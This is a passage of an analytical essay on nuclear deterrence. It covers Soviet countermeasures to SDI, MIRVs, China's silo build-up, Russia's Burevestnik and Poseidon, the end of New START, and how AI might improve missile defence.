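This comparison is too favourable to countermeasures. The industry had put almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite into SK-1000, including the Mir space station, so a large part of that money had little to do with missile defence. The one unit also excludes improvements to missiles. In an earlier summary, Podvig (2013) wrote that technical countermeasures in general would have cost no more than 5% of the Soviet version of SDI, but the figure in the archive covers only Kontseptsiya-R. He also warns that Soviet cost data are very unreliable. Attacking satellites probably did look far cheaper than copying them, but no exact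 ratio is reliable.

Very little of this reached service. The leadership treated the missile improvements as a contingency in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Three projects had flown by 1990. Two were ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, one of which entered service in April 1991 and left it in August 1993. The third was a glide vehicle called Albatros. The Soviet government approved its development in February 1987, fifteen years before the ABM Treaty ended, and it flew twice in 1990. Albatros later became Avangard, the glider that Russia tested in 2004.

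Podvig argues that the plans were useful even though the Soviet Union did not carry them out, because they showed Soviet leaders that they could counter SDI cheaply. In his account, the leaders then felt safe enough to drop their objections and negotiate cuts in their missiles. Westwick thinks they took longer to drop their objections, since they kept linking SDI to the strategic arms talks until 1989.

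Westwick also suggests that the Soviets feared SDI could be used to attack them, since a laser in orbit that could destroy a rising missile might also strike the ground with almost no warning. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon". American physicists who studied the idea for the State Department judged such weapons feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI had no such purpose, but the Soviet side was not reassured. If Westwick is right, better decoys would have dealt with only part of the fear, because a rival may also worry that a defensive technology could be used to attack.

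### Old projects with a new purpose

Kataev's papers also show how the Soviet arms industry used SDI to promote its own projects. Most of the expensive projects in the 1985 packages were already years old. Skif dated from 1976, and the government had approved the new Moscow defences in 1978. Podvig thinks the industry added its ordinary rockets and satellites to SK-1000 because an answer to SDI was more likely to be funded. Albatros came from the only missile design bureau that had no intercontinental missile in development, and the project was its way of getting one. When the Foreign Ministry tried to end one of the anti-satellite weapons in 1989 and 1990, the industry saved it by arguing that the Soviet Union would need it to destroy SDI satellites, or at least as something to trade away.

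The Soviet arms industry could also win approval for a weapon because the Americans had one. In November 1984 the United States tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, and two weeks later the Soviet government ordered a similar one, which the industry did not describe as an answer to SDI.

Gorbachev found the arms industry hard to control. It told him that the Soviet Union could not agree to any cuts while SDI continued. Podvig suggests that Gorbachev pressed Reagan to limit SDI partly to get help in restraining his own arms makers. This is an interpretation, but it is consistent with his officials' repeated removal of weapons experiments from the industry's spacecraft.

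The Soviet record makes it more credible that design institutes promoted Poseidon and Burevestnik in the same way. But the industry's success in the 1980s depended on political leaders, who approved its packages when they were alarmed and withdrew support two years later when they preferred an arms agreement. The institutes behind Poseidon and Burevestnik would likewise have needed a government that wanted their weapons.

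Neither weapon has an obvious predecessor among the dozens of projects that Podvig describes. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that both began as answers to SDI, because the papers he used are one official's collection, and a torpedo project might have belonged to the shipbuilding ministry, which ran none of these programmes.

### Multiple warheads

In the 1960s it was the United States that worried about a rival's defences. *Analogous Response Redux* (Burke, 2020) reports that a Soviet interceptor destroyed a ballistic missile in a test on 4 March 1961. The Soviet Union went on to build a missile defence around Moscow, which NATO called Galosh. American officials also worried about a second system, near Tallinn, but it turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft.

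The United States first answered with decoys, which proved difficult to make. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* begins its history with formal work by the US Air Force in 1958. In 1967 only the Titan II missile carried dedicated decoys. In tests, the clouds of metal strips meant to hide the Minuteman missile's warhead did not fully cover it. The navy took nearly three years to develop decoys and jammers for its submarine missiles, and they would have failed against Galosh because they did not suit its radars. By 1978 the main research programme, which included work on manoeuvring warheads, had cost $9.4 billion in 2024 prices.

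CSIS argues from this history that Iran and North Korea would also find decoys hard to build. The earlier example, in which nine indistinguishable decoys accompanied every warhead, looks optimistic given that the United States struggled for a decade to make far less. Russia, however, has had much longer to practise than either country. Soviet engineers also began in 1958, and though their first tests went poorly, most of their later missiles carried some kind of countermeasure.

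The search for better decoys led designers to put several real warheads on one missile instead, because a convincing decoy took up nearly as much room as a warhead and cost about as much. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), sit on a small final stage called a bus, which adjusts its course after each release so that the next warhead goes to a different target. According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the idea became practical in 1962, when weapons laboratories had made hydrogen bombs small enough and engineers had built space vehicles that could place several satellites in different orbits.

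The United States deployed its first missile with independently targetable warheads, the three-warhead Minuteman III, in 1970. A submarine missile with up to 14 followed a year later. If a defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, a missile with three warheads uses up 12 and one with 14 uses up 56, more than the 44 in today's American homeland defence.

It is less clear that the United States deployed MIRVs because of Soviet defences. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* collects conflicting explanations from officials and strategists. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, told the Senate in 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. But in 1969 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had told the Senate that dropping several warheads on the same target was enough to exhaust a defence, and that a state needs to aim them separately only to destroy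 many scattered targets. Robert McNamara, an earlier defence secretary, had given both reasons. A classified government history from 1976 lists the "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the benefits planners expected.

Events after 1972 support Wohlstetter. The ABM Treaty kept Soviet defences very small, yet the United States went on deploying MIRVs and making them more accurate. In a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that this was because successive administrations wanted counterforce weapons to deter the Soviet Union and reassure allies. American organisations, too, could use a rival's defences to get the weapons they preferred. According to Green and Long, the navy's missile office avoided a large warhead it did not want, helped by the argument that many small ones would penetrate defences better.

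The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from 1975, and by the end of the Cold War each side had more than 10,000 warheads. The defences that had helped to justify MIRVs hardly grew. A response to a defence can therefore long outlast the fear that prompted it, especially once the rival has copied the response.

### China's silos and Golden Dome

China is the most important current case because a defence too thin to matter to Russia could matter a great deal to a state with a small arsenal. For decades China had about 300 warheads, only a third of them on intercontinental weapons, according to The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it now has about 600. Liang (2026) counts 350 new missile silos in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, most of them in three desert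 fields that outside analysts found in satellite images in 2021. American intelligence believed in December 2025 that about 100 of the silos held missiles, and it expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The missiles are ordinary solid-fuelled ones. More of them would strain an American defence, but the silos also protect against a first strike. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them. Targeting 350 silos with two warheads each would take 700 American warheads, 45% of the number New START allowed.

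China's government has never given a clear reason for the expansion. In a November 2025 policy paper, it accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense" and said it was improving its own forces' ability to penetrate defences. China has also acted on its objections before, even when this harmed its own interests. In 2017 it put economic pressure on South Korea for accepting an American missile defence battery, as Van Oudenaren (2025) recalls in *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative*. This is better evidence of real concern than speeches, although the battery's radar may have worried Beijing more than its interceptors.

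The Strategist doubts that China's build-up is a response to American missile defences. It notes that the build-up began years before Golden Dome, that American defences had not advanced dramatically in the previous decade, and that China justifies its own missile defence programme in the same policy paper. The first two points rule out Golden Dome as the original cause, but China may still have feared what would follow the end of the ABM Treaty. The third shows only that China wants defences for itself, as the Soviet Union did in 1985.

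Other explanations give missile defence a smaller part. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that the size of China's arsenal has always followed its leaders' view of their main adversary. They were satisfied with the force of the 1980s, which was built against the Soviet Union, but are now preparing for the United States. In Krepon and colleagues' collection, Jeffrey Lewis suggests that China first put several warheads on a missile mainly to show that it had mastered the technology. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks that misperception, more than deliberate strategy, increasingly shapes US-Chinese relations. If so, China's reaction to American plans might not be predictable even from a careful account of them.

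In the summer of 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled around the Earth before descending towards a target in China, according to American officials. A weapon of this kind could approach the United States from the south, away from the radars that watch the usual route over the Arctic. From 1969 to 1983 the Soviet Union had an orbital nuclear weapon with the same advantage. China's foreign ministry said the test was of a reusable spacecraft, and China has not announced plans to deploy such a weapon.

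China has protested many times against Golden Dome but has so far made no distinct military response. Van Oudenaren found that officials were particularly worried that the United States would try to stop missiles before their launch. One state media article discussed whether Golden Dome was a real threat or a "paper tiger". It cited an American Physical Society estimate that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take 16,000 interceptors in space, because at any moment nearly all of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. It also cited a former American official who thought a system of 273 interceptors would succeed 96% of the time. The article concluded that Golden Dome would be destabilising in either case, so doubts about whether a defence works do not necessarily calm a rival.

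Missiles are cheaper than the defences against them, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* notes. China already has some 250 new, empty silos, so adding missiles would also be its most convenient answer to a rival's defences.

### North Korea's underwater drone

North Korea has the weapon that most resembles Poseidon. In March 2023 its state media announced a test of Haeil ("tsunami"), an underwater drone that was supposed to carry a nuclear warhead into enemy ports and raise a radioactive wave. A second version reportedly covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours that April, which is a speed of

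1,000 km ÷ 71 h ≈ 14 km/h

North Korea did not claim that the drone had a reactor. At that range it could reach ports in South Korea and Japan but not the United States, and at that speed a warship could easily outrun it. South Korea's military said the claims were probably exaggerated or made up. A slow drone could carry a small nuclear warhead, but no outside observer has confirmed that North Korea has built such a weapon.

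The evidence for North Korea's more ordinary weapons is much better. When the North fired two types of cruise missile in October 2026, possibly from a submarine, South Korea's military tracked them throughout their flight, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires strategic cruise missiles, possibly from nuclear attack submarine* (2026). The next day North Korea tested a torpedo that it said used artificial intelligence. Its first report of the test included no pictures (Sokolin, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, 2026). North Korea's navy is due to receive a new torpedo from early 2027 (Zwirko, *North Korea says navy to deploy new ‘high-speed torpedo’ in early 2027*, 2026). There is no sign that this torpedo is Haeil.

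Haeil, a drone, would avoid the interceptors that protect South Korea and Japan, but it cannot cross the Pacific. Building a few more ballistic missiles is a much simpler and more effective way for North Korea to get past the American homeland defence. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it would have none left for the twelfth.

### Cost, time and how common exotic weapons are

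The table compares one well-documented example of each kind of response.

| Response | Example | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add numbers | American multiple warheads | 8 years (1962–1970) | Each warhead about as much as a heavy decoy |
| Add decoys | American decoys for Titan II and Minuteman | 7 to 10 years from 1958 | $9.4 billion by 1978, with other research |
| Avoid the defence | Albatros, later Avangard | 32 years (1987–2019) | Unknown |
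| Attack the defence | Soviet anti-satellite weapon | At least 7 years (1984–1991) | Whole programme about 5% of D-20 |
| Copy the defence | New defence around Moscow | 11 years (1978–1989) | Largest part of D-20 |
| Bargain over it | ABM Treaty | Under 3 years of talks (1969–1972) | Very little, but the rival must agree |

Avangard took 32 years partly because the Soviet Union collapsed in the middle of its tests, so that figure exaggerates the technical difficulty. The Soviet Union developed its anti-satellite weapon quickly because it was upgrading an existing one. A state that already has a suitable missile can expand its arsenal faster than the table suggests. China, for example, had filled about 100 of its new silos with missiles within five years of their discovery.

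Bargaining was the fastest and cheapest response, but it depended on the rival being willing to give up its defence. It worked in 1972. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later said that the United States had obtained that year's limits on Soviet missiles only because it had a missile defence programme to trade. Bargaining failed at Reykjavik, where Reagan refused to trade SDI.

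Exotic weapons were at most a supplement to the main response in all four cases. The United States put more warheads on ordinary missiles, China is building silos for them, and North Korea relies on ballistic and cruise missiles. The Soviet Union planned to improve its missiles and to attack satellites. Three of the four also pursued something exotic, as the Soviet glide vehicle, the Chinese orbital test and the North Korean drone show. Russia is likewise adding a few exotic weapons to a large force of ordinary missiles, although their nuclear propulsion is unusual. The 30 Poseidons it reportedly plans would equal less than 2% of the strategic warheads it deploys.

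Four cases cannot show how often states choose exotic weapons. Even if they were a random sample, finding none in which an exotic weapon was the main response would be compatible with a true share, *p*, as high as

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 53%

at the usual 95% level of confidence. And they are not a random sample. They are famous because the states responded visibly, whereas a government that decides to ignore a rival's defence leaves no weapon for historians to study. Secret programmes are missing too, and the cases influenced one another.

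In 1984 the Soviet Union began sending submarines with nuclear cruise missiles to patrol off the American coast. Burke shows that the patrols were a response to the new American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and that Moscow wanted to put the United States in the same position. The patrols are easy to mistake for an attempt to avoid SDI, because they began a year after Reagan announced it and the cruise missiles would have flown beneath any defence against ballistic missiles.

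## Do such weapons make nuclear war more or less likely?

Russia could already devastate the United States before it flew Burevestnik or launched a Poseidon. Hecla and Kemp point out that experts see no imminent collapse in its ability to retaliate, even though some of its older forces are declining and American defences are growing. A few dozen extra weapons are therefore unlikely to change the risk of war much in either direction. They could still change it somewhat by making retaliation more certain, altering what leaders do in a crisis, feeding the arms race or causing accidents.

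### Retaliation

The case that these weapons make nuclear war less likely starts from mutual vulnerability. If Russia is sure it can retaliate after a first strike, it has less reason to fire early, and an American president who is also sure of this has less reason to attack. Hecla and Kemp accept that, on this view, Burevestnik is stabilising to the extent that it would get through defences that stop other missiles.

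The size of this benefit depends on the defences. In the earlier example with 400 interceptors, there was about a 6% chance that none of Russia's 75 surviving warheads would land. Suppose that one submarine is at sea with six Poseidons, and that each torpedo has a one-in-three chance of reaching its target. The chance that nothing lands at all is then

0.06 × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.005

or half of one per cent. But the six torpedoes travel on the same submarine, and an American crew that sinks it destroys all six. If the submarine has a one-in-three chance of surviving, and all its torpedoes work when it does, the chance that nothing lands is 0.06 × 2/3, or 4%. That is hardly better than having no Poseidons.

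A president who would accept a 94% chance of losing at least one city is unlikely to be stopped by a 99.5% chance. Against the 44 interceptors that exist today, about 64 of the 75 warheads would land anyway. CSIS likewise argues that Russia can threaten the American homeland just as well with intercontinental ballistic missiles.

More certain retaliation can also do harm, because a government that no longer fears a nuclear attack may take more risks below the nuclear level. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Starchak gives some reason to worry about it. In his account, Moscow sees the two weapons as a way to compensate for American superiority in conventional precision missiles, much as it has used short-range nuclear weapons to make up for NATO's stronger conventional forces. He adds that they even serve as an alternative to Russian bases in Latin America.

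Russia's continued nuclear threats are poor evidence that the new weapons have made it bolder, because Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, was making such threats well before the long flight of Burevestnik. In November 2026 he wrote that massive non-nuclear attacks that cause catastrophes could justify a "preventive nuclear attack", according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026).

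### Launching early in a crisis

Hecla and Kemp compare launching Burevestnik early, to save it from a first strike, to moving missile trucks out of their garrisons or sending submarines to sea. In a crisis, such a launch could be a clear warning that persuades the other side to back down, or look like the first stage of an attack.

The comparison with trucks and submarines is too favourable to Burevestnik, because they can return to base and Russia has never shown that the missile can land. If it can't, Russia must eventually either attack with it or crash it, along with its reactor and nuclear warhead. The missile would wear out after tens to hundreds of hours, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days, or 312 hours. Russia's missiles could easily wear out during a crisis, forcing it to choose between ditching them and attacking.

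American leaders would meanwhile have to guess what the launch meant. Suppose that before it they saw a 5% chance that Russia was planning to strike first. Suppose also that Russia would put Burevestniks in the air 30% of the time if it were planning an attack, and 10% of the time if it only wanted to protect them. After the launch, the chance of an attack is

(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

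The innocent explanation is still far more likely. But no president could ignore a one-in-seven chance of nuclear attack, and the obvious precautions, such as dispersing bombers, would look threatening to Moscow. The 30% estimate may well be too high, since a slow missile is an odd way to start a surprise attack. If an attacker were no more likely than a frightened government to launch early, the launch would give the president no new reason to fear an attack.

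Burevestnik's path would also be harder to predict than a ballistic missile's. Within minutes of a ballistic missile's launch, computers can predict roughly where it will land. Satellites might detect Burevestnik's boosters, but after five hours the missile could be anywhere within about 4,700 kilometres of its base, and it might not be heading for the United States. Hecla and Kemp think that an unknown route and arrival time could increase fears of surprise attack and encourage escalation.

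Burevestnik's long flight time does not rule out a first strike, since Russia could launch several missiles at different times and have them arrive together. A low-flying missile might give a command post only a couple of minutes' warning. But a Russian submarine near the American coast can already fire cruise missiles that would arrive with as little warning, without first exposing them to detection for most of a day, so Burevestnik adds little to the danger of a surprise attack. The greater problem is that a president might know for many hours that nuclear missiles were in the air without knowing where they were going.

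### A torpedo that arrives after the war

Poseidon is safer in one respect. It takes days to cross an ocean, so it cannot disarm anyone, and neither side would gain from firing it first. Russia can also send the submarine that carries it to sea as a warning, then recall it. A Russian leader who trusted Poseidon to survive would have less reason to launch ballistic missiles in response to a radar warning that might be false.

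However, Russia has only two submarines that can carry Poseidon. In a conventional war, the United States would have good military reasons to sink them before they could launch. Moscow might see the loss of one as the start of an American campaign against its whole nuclear force. Starchak adds that Poseidon could carry a conventional warhead. Starchak also suggests that Russia may come to regard Burevestnik as a weapon for fighting wars as well as deterring them, since Putin has said that the military has yet to decide what class of weapon it is. If both weapons had conventional versions, an American commander who detected one could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

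A Poseidon could also still be travelling after the war had ended. Suppose the two governments agree a ceasefire on the second day, and on the fourth a torpedo launched before the agreement destroys an American port. The American president would have to decide whether Russia had broken the ceasefire or had been unable to stop the weapon. Burevestnik poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it would take about eight hours to reach Washington by the shortest route and longer by a roundabout one.

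A slow weapon also gives Russia and the United States time to end a war before the weapon strikes, which they do not have once a ballistic missile is launched. But this helps only if Russia can recall the weapon or is willing to tell the United States where to find it. Otherwise, the weapon could strike after the two countries have stopped fighting, so the delay is more likely to restart a war than to stop one.

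The same difficulty affects proposals to use the weapons after an attack has killed Russia's leaders. Hecla and Kemp suggest that Burevestnik could fly for a long time and attack if that happened. Asia Times describes Thomas Siu's version for Poseidon, in which the automatic command system Perimeter would send the order after losing contact with Moscow and detecting nuclear explosions with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. A serious argument for such a system is that if killing the Russian president does not prevent retaliation, an enemy has less reason to try, and the president does not have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

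A system that works without leaders could also launch by mistake, or continue a war that nobody had the authority to end. Hecla and Kemp call their suggestion speculative, and Russia has not confirmed any plan to use such a system with either weapon. Russia also built Perimeter to order launches of ballistic missiles, so the risk of an automatic system launching by mistake is decades old. With the new weapons, people would have longer to discover the mistake but might have no way to correct it.

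### Accidents and shooting down a test

Accidents are the danger with the best evidence so far, since the Nyonoksa explosion killed five people. Hecla and Kemp suggest the peacetime hazards of testing, accidents and recovery may be the most serious issue Burevestnik raises. The missile is a flying reactor with no containment building, and they doubt Russia can safely operate it near people even if the fuel retains all its radioactive material.

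A crash would probably release far less radioactive material than a major reactor accident. The October 2025 flight split about three grams of uranium, which would leave roughly 0.3 terabecquerels of caesium-137 in the core. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 85,000 terabecquerels, more than 250,000 times as much. The missile's core would also contain about 200 terabecquerels of iodine-131, a serious hazard to people nearby for several weeks. Longer flights would leave more of both, but the damage would still be mostly local.

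Hecla and Kemp warn that neighbouring governments have a reason to shoot down a test missile before it crashes, to protect their people, and that this could lead to an escalation nobody intended. Norway's mainland is less than an hour's flight from the launch pad on Novaya Zemlya. If a missile strayed towards it, the Norwegian government would have that long to decide whether it was seeing a failed test or an attack. Russia might treat an interception as an attack on its nuclear forces.

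Russia can reduce this risk by making test missiles circle near Novaya Zemlya, as it reportedly did in 2025. Shooting one down over land would scatter the reactor core the defender was worried about, so interception makes sense mainly over open water. Neither point would do much to reassure a government watching a missile approach its coast.

Poseidon is less dangerous than Burevestnik to people on land because the sea shields its reactor and dilutes any leak. Secrecy is the greater concern. Under a 1988 agreement, Russia and the United States must announce launches of their long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours in advance, but the agreement doesn't cover Poseidon or Burevestnik because neither is ballistic. Russia's Foreign Ministry has stressed that Russia has no duty to give notice of Poseidon tests, and Starchak thinks this could keep the United States on constant alert. That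 seems exaggerated for the 2025 test, which took place in the Kara Sea, several days' travel from any American port. But Russia would lose almost nothing by giving notice of tests, and doing so would make misunderstandings less likely.

### The arms race and America's reaction

Russian officials and their supporters claim that a very small number of these weapons is enough. If so, the weapons need not start another arms race. A government that trusted 30 torpedoes to get through might see no need to build hundreds of ballistic missiles. Podvig's account of the 1980s even suggests that confidence in cheap countermeasures helped Soviet leaders to negotiate.

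Starchak expects confidence to have the opposite effect today, because a government that believes it is ahead sees less reason to make concessions. He also cites Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, who thinks it will be extremely difficult to include the weapons in a treaty unless the United States builds something comparable, because otherwise Washington will have nothing similar to trade. Some American experts are already discussing a nuclear-powered underwater drone. The United States hardly needs one to reach Russia, so the drone would mainly be something to trade in negotiations.

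The most visible US reaction concerned nuclear testing. On 30 October 2025, the day after Putin announced the Poseidon test, President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing them. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "non-critical explosions" (Giacomo 2025, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). In such a test, engineers check parts of a weapon without starting a nuclear chain reaction.

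CSIS describes Trump's order to resume nuclear testing as a response to Burevestnik, and the timing supports this. But Russia had tested delivery systems, which the United States also does regularly, and American officials soon justified the order on other grounds. On 6 February 2026 they accused China of secret nuclear tests, TWZ reported in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges (Updated)*. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues for taking such charges seriously, citing a congressional committee that already suspected China in 1999 of continuing to test. The Russian launches therefore look more like the occasion for Trump's order than its main cause.

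The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion equal to 10 tons of TNT, about a 1,500th of the Hiroshima bomb, on 22 June 2020. Tests this small are hard to detect. China denies the charge, and Kimball's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026) argues that the seismic data do not show conclusively that the event was nuclear. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, nevertheless said in February 2026 that the United States was ready to carry out its own low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026).

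It has been slow to do so. Kimball cites an internal plan from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, to carry out Trump's order before the end of 2028. The agency has also said that there is no technical or military basis for resuming explosive tests. NNSA (2026) announced that it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests.

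Resuming nuclear test explosions would probably help America's rivals more than the United States. The United States already has the most data, having conducted 1,030 of the 2,056 test explosions that Giacomo counts since 1945. Russia and China could also test sooner. The New York Times' *Trump’s call to resume nuclear testing after decades revives a Cold War debate* cites experts who think both are ready to test fairly quickly, while the United States has made few serious preparations. Russia had promised not to test unless the United States did so first, but it responded to Trump's order by drafting options for new tests, according to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats.

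### What New START covered

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It counted only intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It therefore covered Sarmat, which is an intercontinental missile, and Avangard, which is launched on one, but not the other four weapons in Putin's 2018 speech: Burevestnik, Poseidon, the air-launched missile and the laser. Russia accepted that the treaty covered Sarmat and Avangard, and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019.

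This gap was smaller than another that both governments had accepted from the start. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, but Russia's Tu-160 can carry 12 nuclear cruise missiles. Three fully loaded Tu-160s could carry 33 warheads that the treaty did not count, more than the 30 Poseidons that Russia reportedly plans.

Article V gave the two countries a way to discuss the gap. Either could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission, though the other did not have to accept limits on it. The article also banned converting offensive launchers for interceptors, but the United States gave up little by agreeing to this, and the silos it had already converted in California were exempt. In the preamble, the two countries recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty did not limit the number of interceptors.

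New START was already weakened when it expired. Inspections stopped during the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it promised to respect the main limits. Putin later offered to keep to those limits for another year. CSIS advised caution because the offer did not include inspections and Russia probably lacked the means to expand its forces quickly anyway. Starchak thought the offer would mainly preserve Russia's advantage while preventing the United States from enlarging its arsenal.

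Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions that the two governments reportedly had an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, which would have run out in August.

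No negotiations had begun by December. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the end of New START, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Washington was meanwhile pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026) in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*.

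On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin admitted that their declaration was not ambitious, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control. That may have been the most hopeful sign, though it is easy to read too much into one statement.

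The end of the treaty probably matters more to the arms race than Burevestnik and Poseidon do. Cole reports that satellite images from November 2026 suggest Sarmat may at last be entering service. Nothing now limits how many warheads Russia puts on it, and the United States is also free to load more onto its own missiles. Both militaries will also have to plan with less information about each other, which usually leads them to assume the worst.

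### Why the verdicts differ

Hecla and Kemp call Burevestnik's effect on stability ambiguous. Bazylczyk and Freeman of CSIS conclude that it does not change the balance between Russia and the United States. Starchak sees "unlimited potential for escalation" in both weapons. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Bazylczyk and Freeman compare what each country could destroy, whereas Starchak describes what the two governments believe and how they are likely to act. Weapons that do not change the balance can still make a government overconfident. Bazylczyk and Freeman also argue that Putin uses Burevestnik to frighten American decision-makers, which would be pointless if only the balance of forces mattered.

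Hecla and Kemp disagree with CSIS more deeply about the future. CSIS assumes that Golden Dome will protect selected places and leave Russia's second strike intact, so Russia gains almost nothing from exotic weapons. If the United States instead built a defence that could stop nearly all ballistic warheads, a few dozen weapons that avoided it might make up much of Russia's remaining retaliation, and the CSIS verdict would no longer hold. Hecla and Kemp allow for this by treating Burevestnik as a hedge. Their verdict is ambiguous because the missile's long flight might preserve Russia's ability to retaliate but also makes an early launch very hard to interpret.

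Analysts also disagree about what a more confident Russia would do. The stabilising case that Hecla and Kemp describe depends on Russia relaxing once its ability to retaliate is secure, while Starchak expects it to demand more. Events since he wrote in January 2026 do not settle the matter. Peskov's call for talks seems to count against Starchak's view, but it also fits his prediction that Moscow would use American refusals to make Washington look intransigent. Trump's refusal to keep New START's limits had more to do with China than with either weapon. A better test would be whether Russia would give up Poseidon and Burevestnik if the United States offered binding limits on its interceptors in return.

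## Would AI give a leading state a defence worth fearing?

Burevestnik and Poseidon would matter much more if artificial intelligence helped the United States stop most ballistic warheads. An AI-enabled defence depends on machine learning or AI agents to detect, track, decide or coordinate. It involves more than interceptors: software that finds missile trucks before they fire leaves fewer warheads to intercept, and software that disrupts a rival's command network might prevent some launches.

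Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined these possibilities in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained them at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect AI to help with every part of the problem but doubt it will solve any part completely.

### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon and a warhead released together follow the same path. A defence has to tell them apart by small differences in how they move, reflect radar or give off heat. Machine learning suits this task because it can combine readings from many sensors much faster than people can, but it can't use a difference that no sensor recorded.

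In the earlier example with decoys, 75 warheads and 675 decoys approached the United States. Suppose that a classifier recognises 90% of the warheads and mistakes 10% of the decoys for warheads. The number of objects it marks for attack is

(75 × 0.9) + (675 × 0.1) = 135

The classifier lets the defence concentrate on 135 objects instead of 750, but it also dismisses seven or eight real warheads as decoys, and those will land however many interceptors are left.

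A classifier also needs examples to learn from. Winter-Levy points out that America's rivals have good reason to hide data about their decoys, or to distort it when they expect others to watch a missile test. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a case in which the examples didn't match the targets. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%.

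That result became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved a lot since. Better algorithms reduce the problem but do not remove its cause, which is that no American sensor has ever observed a full Russian attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Its engineers needed eleven software changes to make it work. They could make those changes between attacks, but a nuclear attack might be over in half an hour.

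### Assigning interceptors

Once a defence has identified its targets, it must decide which interceptor goes to which warhead. Suppose that 22 warheads approach and that 44 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit, choose among them at random. About three warheads will have no interceptor assigned to them, and the average number that get through is

22 × (1 − 0.8 ÷ 22)⁴⁴ ≈ 4.3

If a computer instead sends exactly two interceptors at each warhead, the average falls to 0.9. Real defences don't fire at random, so better software would improve them by less than this. But assigning interceptors becomes much harder when the sensors and weapons belong to different services and the tracks are uncertain.

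Faster software could also leave time to see whether the first interceptor has missed before firing a second. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of a hit, this would use 1.2 interceptors per warhead on average, so 44 interceptors could engage about 36 warheads. But the second interceptor must still reach the warhead in time, which depends on the rocket's speed and the location of its base, and software can't change either.

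### Finding missile trucks and submarines

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An algorithm that searched them quickly could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to bomb.

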